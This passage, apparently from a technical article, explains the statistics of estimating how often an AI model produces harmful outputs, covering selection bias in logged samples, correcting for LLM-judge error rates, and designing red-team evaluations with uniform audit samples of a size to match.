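| Production turns | Turns in the log | Usual 95% interval, per 100,000 |
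|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 126–174 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 142–158 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 148–152 |

All three intervals miss the true rate, and the one from the largest log is the most misleading because it is the narrowest. Meng measures the loss of accuracy by the size of the random sample that would have the same typical error. Here that size is about 4,000 turns, even for the log of 10 million. In Meng's analysis of polling before the 2016 US election, a correlation of about −0.005 gave 2.3 million responses the same typical error as about 400 random ones.

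If the correlation stays the same, raising the share of traffic kept, $f$, from 10% to 50% would cut the error from 50 to about 17 per 100,000. Weighting can also reduce the error by lowering the correlation, but unequal weights increase the middle term of the formula to $\sqrt{(1-f+CV^2)/f}$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. With a 10% log and weights as unequal as those in the four-cell example, this term rises from 3 to about 9.3, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than two-thirds.

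A developer can't calculate $\rho$ from the log alone, because the log contains only the turns that were selected. But if the developer has measured the true rate once, it can solve the formula for $\rho$ and use the result as a guide for later logs selected in the same way.

### Errors by the judge

So far the calculations have treated the judge's labels as correct. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a harmful output, and $c$ its specificity, the probability that it passes a harmless one. The share of outputs it flags is

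$$q=\theta s+(1-\theta)(1-c).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the same correction as for Pinterest's labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the accuracy of model answers, estimating $s$ and $c$ from outputs that humans have also labelled. The algebra is the same for harm, but false positives matter far more when harm is rare.

Suppose the true harm rate is 0.01%, or 10 per 100,000, and the judge detects 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 9 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. The uncorrected rate is about 109 per 100,000, almost eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false.

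Correcting the rate requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. If humans check 10,000 harmless outputs, the judge will have wrongly flagged about ten of them, and the uncertainty in that count alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 35 per 100,000. Reducing this to 5 would take about 500,000 human-checked harmless outputs. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less, adding about 0.3 per 100,000 even with only 100 human-checked harmful outputs.

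Having humans review everything the judge flags takes less work. In a million random outputs, the judge would flag about 1,090, and reviewers would confirm about 90 as harmful. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the correct rate of 100 harmful outputs per million, with a standard error of about 10 per million. The estimate no longer depends on the false-positive rate, but the evaluator still has to know the sensitivity. Red-teaming can supply enough harmful outputs to estimate it, though these may be easier to recognise than those ordinary users receive.

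The judge's error rates may also depend on the type of prompt. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the harm rate differs between the human-checked outputs and the outputs under evaluation, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If sensitivity and specificity depend on a covariate, they recommend correcting each group separately and then averaging. In the four-cell example, suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs on dangerous subjects but only 0.01% of those on other subjects. Its false-positive rate is then about 1.3% on the red-team sample and 0.05% in production. Subtracting the red-team figure from a production-weighted rate gives a corrected harm rate of about −1.3%.

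Comparing two models is also difficult because the same judge may be more accurate on one than on the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures judge quality by $J=s+c-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that ignores the answer. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, $J$ was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Using one correction for both models can reverse which appears better, and in one of Fiedler's tests it did so with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them. When harms are rare, most flags can be false even if $J$ is high, as in the earlier example, where $J$ is 0.899 and 92% of the judge's flags are false.

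### A design that makes the rate testable

Zhang (2019), in *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample*, argues that a valid estimate from selected data may still require a random sample. An evaluator who plans for this before red-teaming begins can take the following steps:

1. Freeze the model version, system prompt and judging rule until the evaluation ends.
2. Store every attempt, including refusals and abandoned approaches. Where a program chooses the prompts, store the probability of each choice.
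3. Keep a minimum probability for ordinary prompts.
4. Set aside a fixed share of the budget for prompts drawn uniformly from production, and don't tell the judge which prompts these are.
5. Choose the covariates and weights before looking at the labels from the uniform sample.

The fourth step can also provide the minimum probability in the third step. For example, if 20% of 60,000 attempts are uniform draws from production, the evaluator gets an audit sample of 12,000 prompts, and every kind of prompt found in production has a chance of being sampled. The fifth step matters because an evaluator who adjusts the weights until they agree with the audit no longer has an independent test.

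### How large the uniform sample must be

The test compares the number of harmful outputs in the uniform sample with the number expected from the weighted rate. The table shows how many uniform prompts an evaluator needs for about an 80% chance of detecting a twofold error, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. These sample sizes assume that the weighted rate is exact and the judge is perfect.

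| Weighted rate, per 100,000 | Prompts needed if the true rate is double | Prompts needed if the true rate is half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 12,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 120,000 | 250,000 |
| 3.7 | 324,000 | 676,000 |

The evaluator needs enough prompts for the weighted rate to predict about 12 harmful outputs in the first case and 25 in the second. Overestimates are harder to detect because the true rate then produces fewer harmful outputs. A small audit has little power. For example, with 1,000 prompts, a weighted rate of 100 per 100,000 would pass the test 86% of the time even if the true rate were 200 per 100,000.

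Uncertainty in the weighted rate further weakens the test. If the weighted rate has a standard error of 95 per 100,000, as in the four-cell example, the test couldn't reliably distinguish a true rate of 115 from one of 230, even with an unlimited audit. An audit that large would also make the weighted rate unnecessary. The evaluator would first need more ordinary prompts in the selected sample to reduce the standard error.

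### Combining the audit with the weighted rate

If the weighted rate and the rate from a uniform audit agree, the evaluator can average them, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the weighted rate is 100 per 100,000 with a standard error of 20, and an audit of 10,000 uniformly sampled prompts finds 14 harmful outputs, a rate of 140 per 100,000. If the true rate were 100, the audit's standard error would be about 32. The two rates differ by about one standard error of their difference, and the combined estimate is 111 with a standard error of 17. The evaluator should calculate the audit's variance from an assumed rate, not from the observed count, because an audit that found no harmful outputs would otherwise appear to have no variance and would pull the combined estimate to zero.

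Gao and Yang (2023), in *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples*, study a rule that combines the two samples if they pass a test of agreement and otherwise uses only the random sample. The ordinary confidence interval isn't valid under this rule, because chance affects which of two formulas produces the estimate. They derive an interval that accounts for this and choose the test's threshold to minimise the expected squared error. The rule is risky when the random audit sample is small, because large errors will often pass the test and enter the combined estimate.

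Zhang argues that a large selected sample can greatly reduce the size of the random sample needed. An augmented estimator can do this by fitting the harm model to the selected sample and taking the residuals from the random one. When harms are rare, the reduction is small because most of the variation comes from whether a particular prompt draws a harmful answer. In the four-cell example, even knowing the exact harm probability in each cell would shrink the required random sample by only about 14%.
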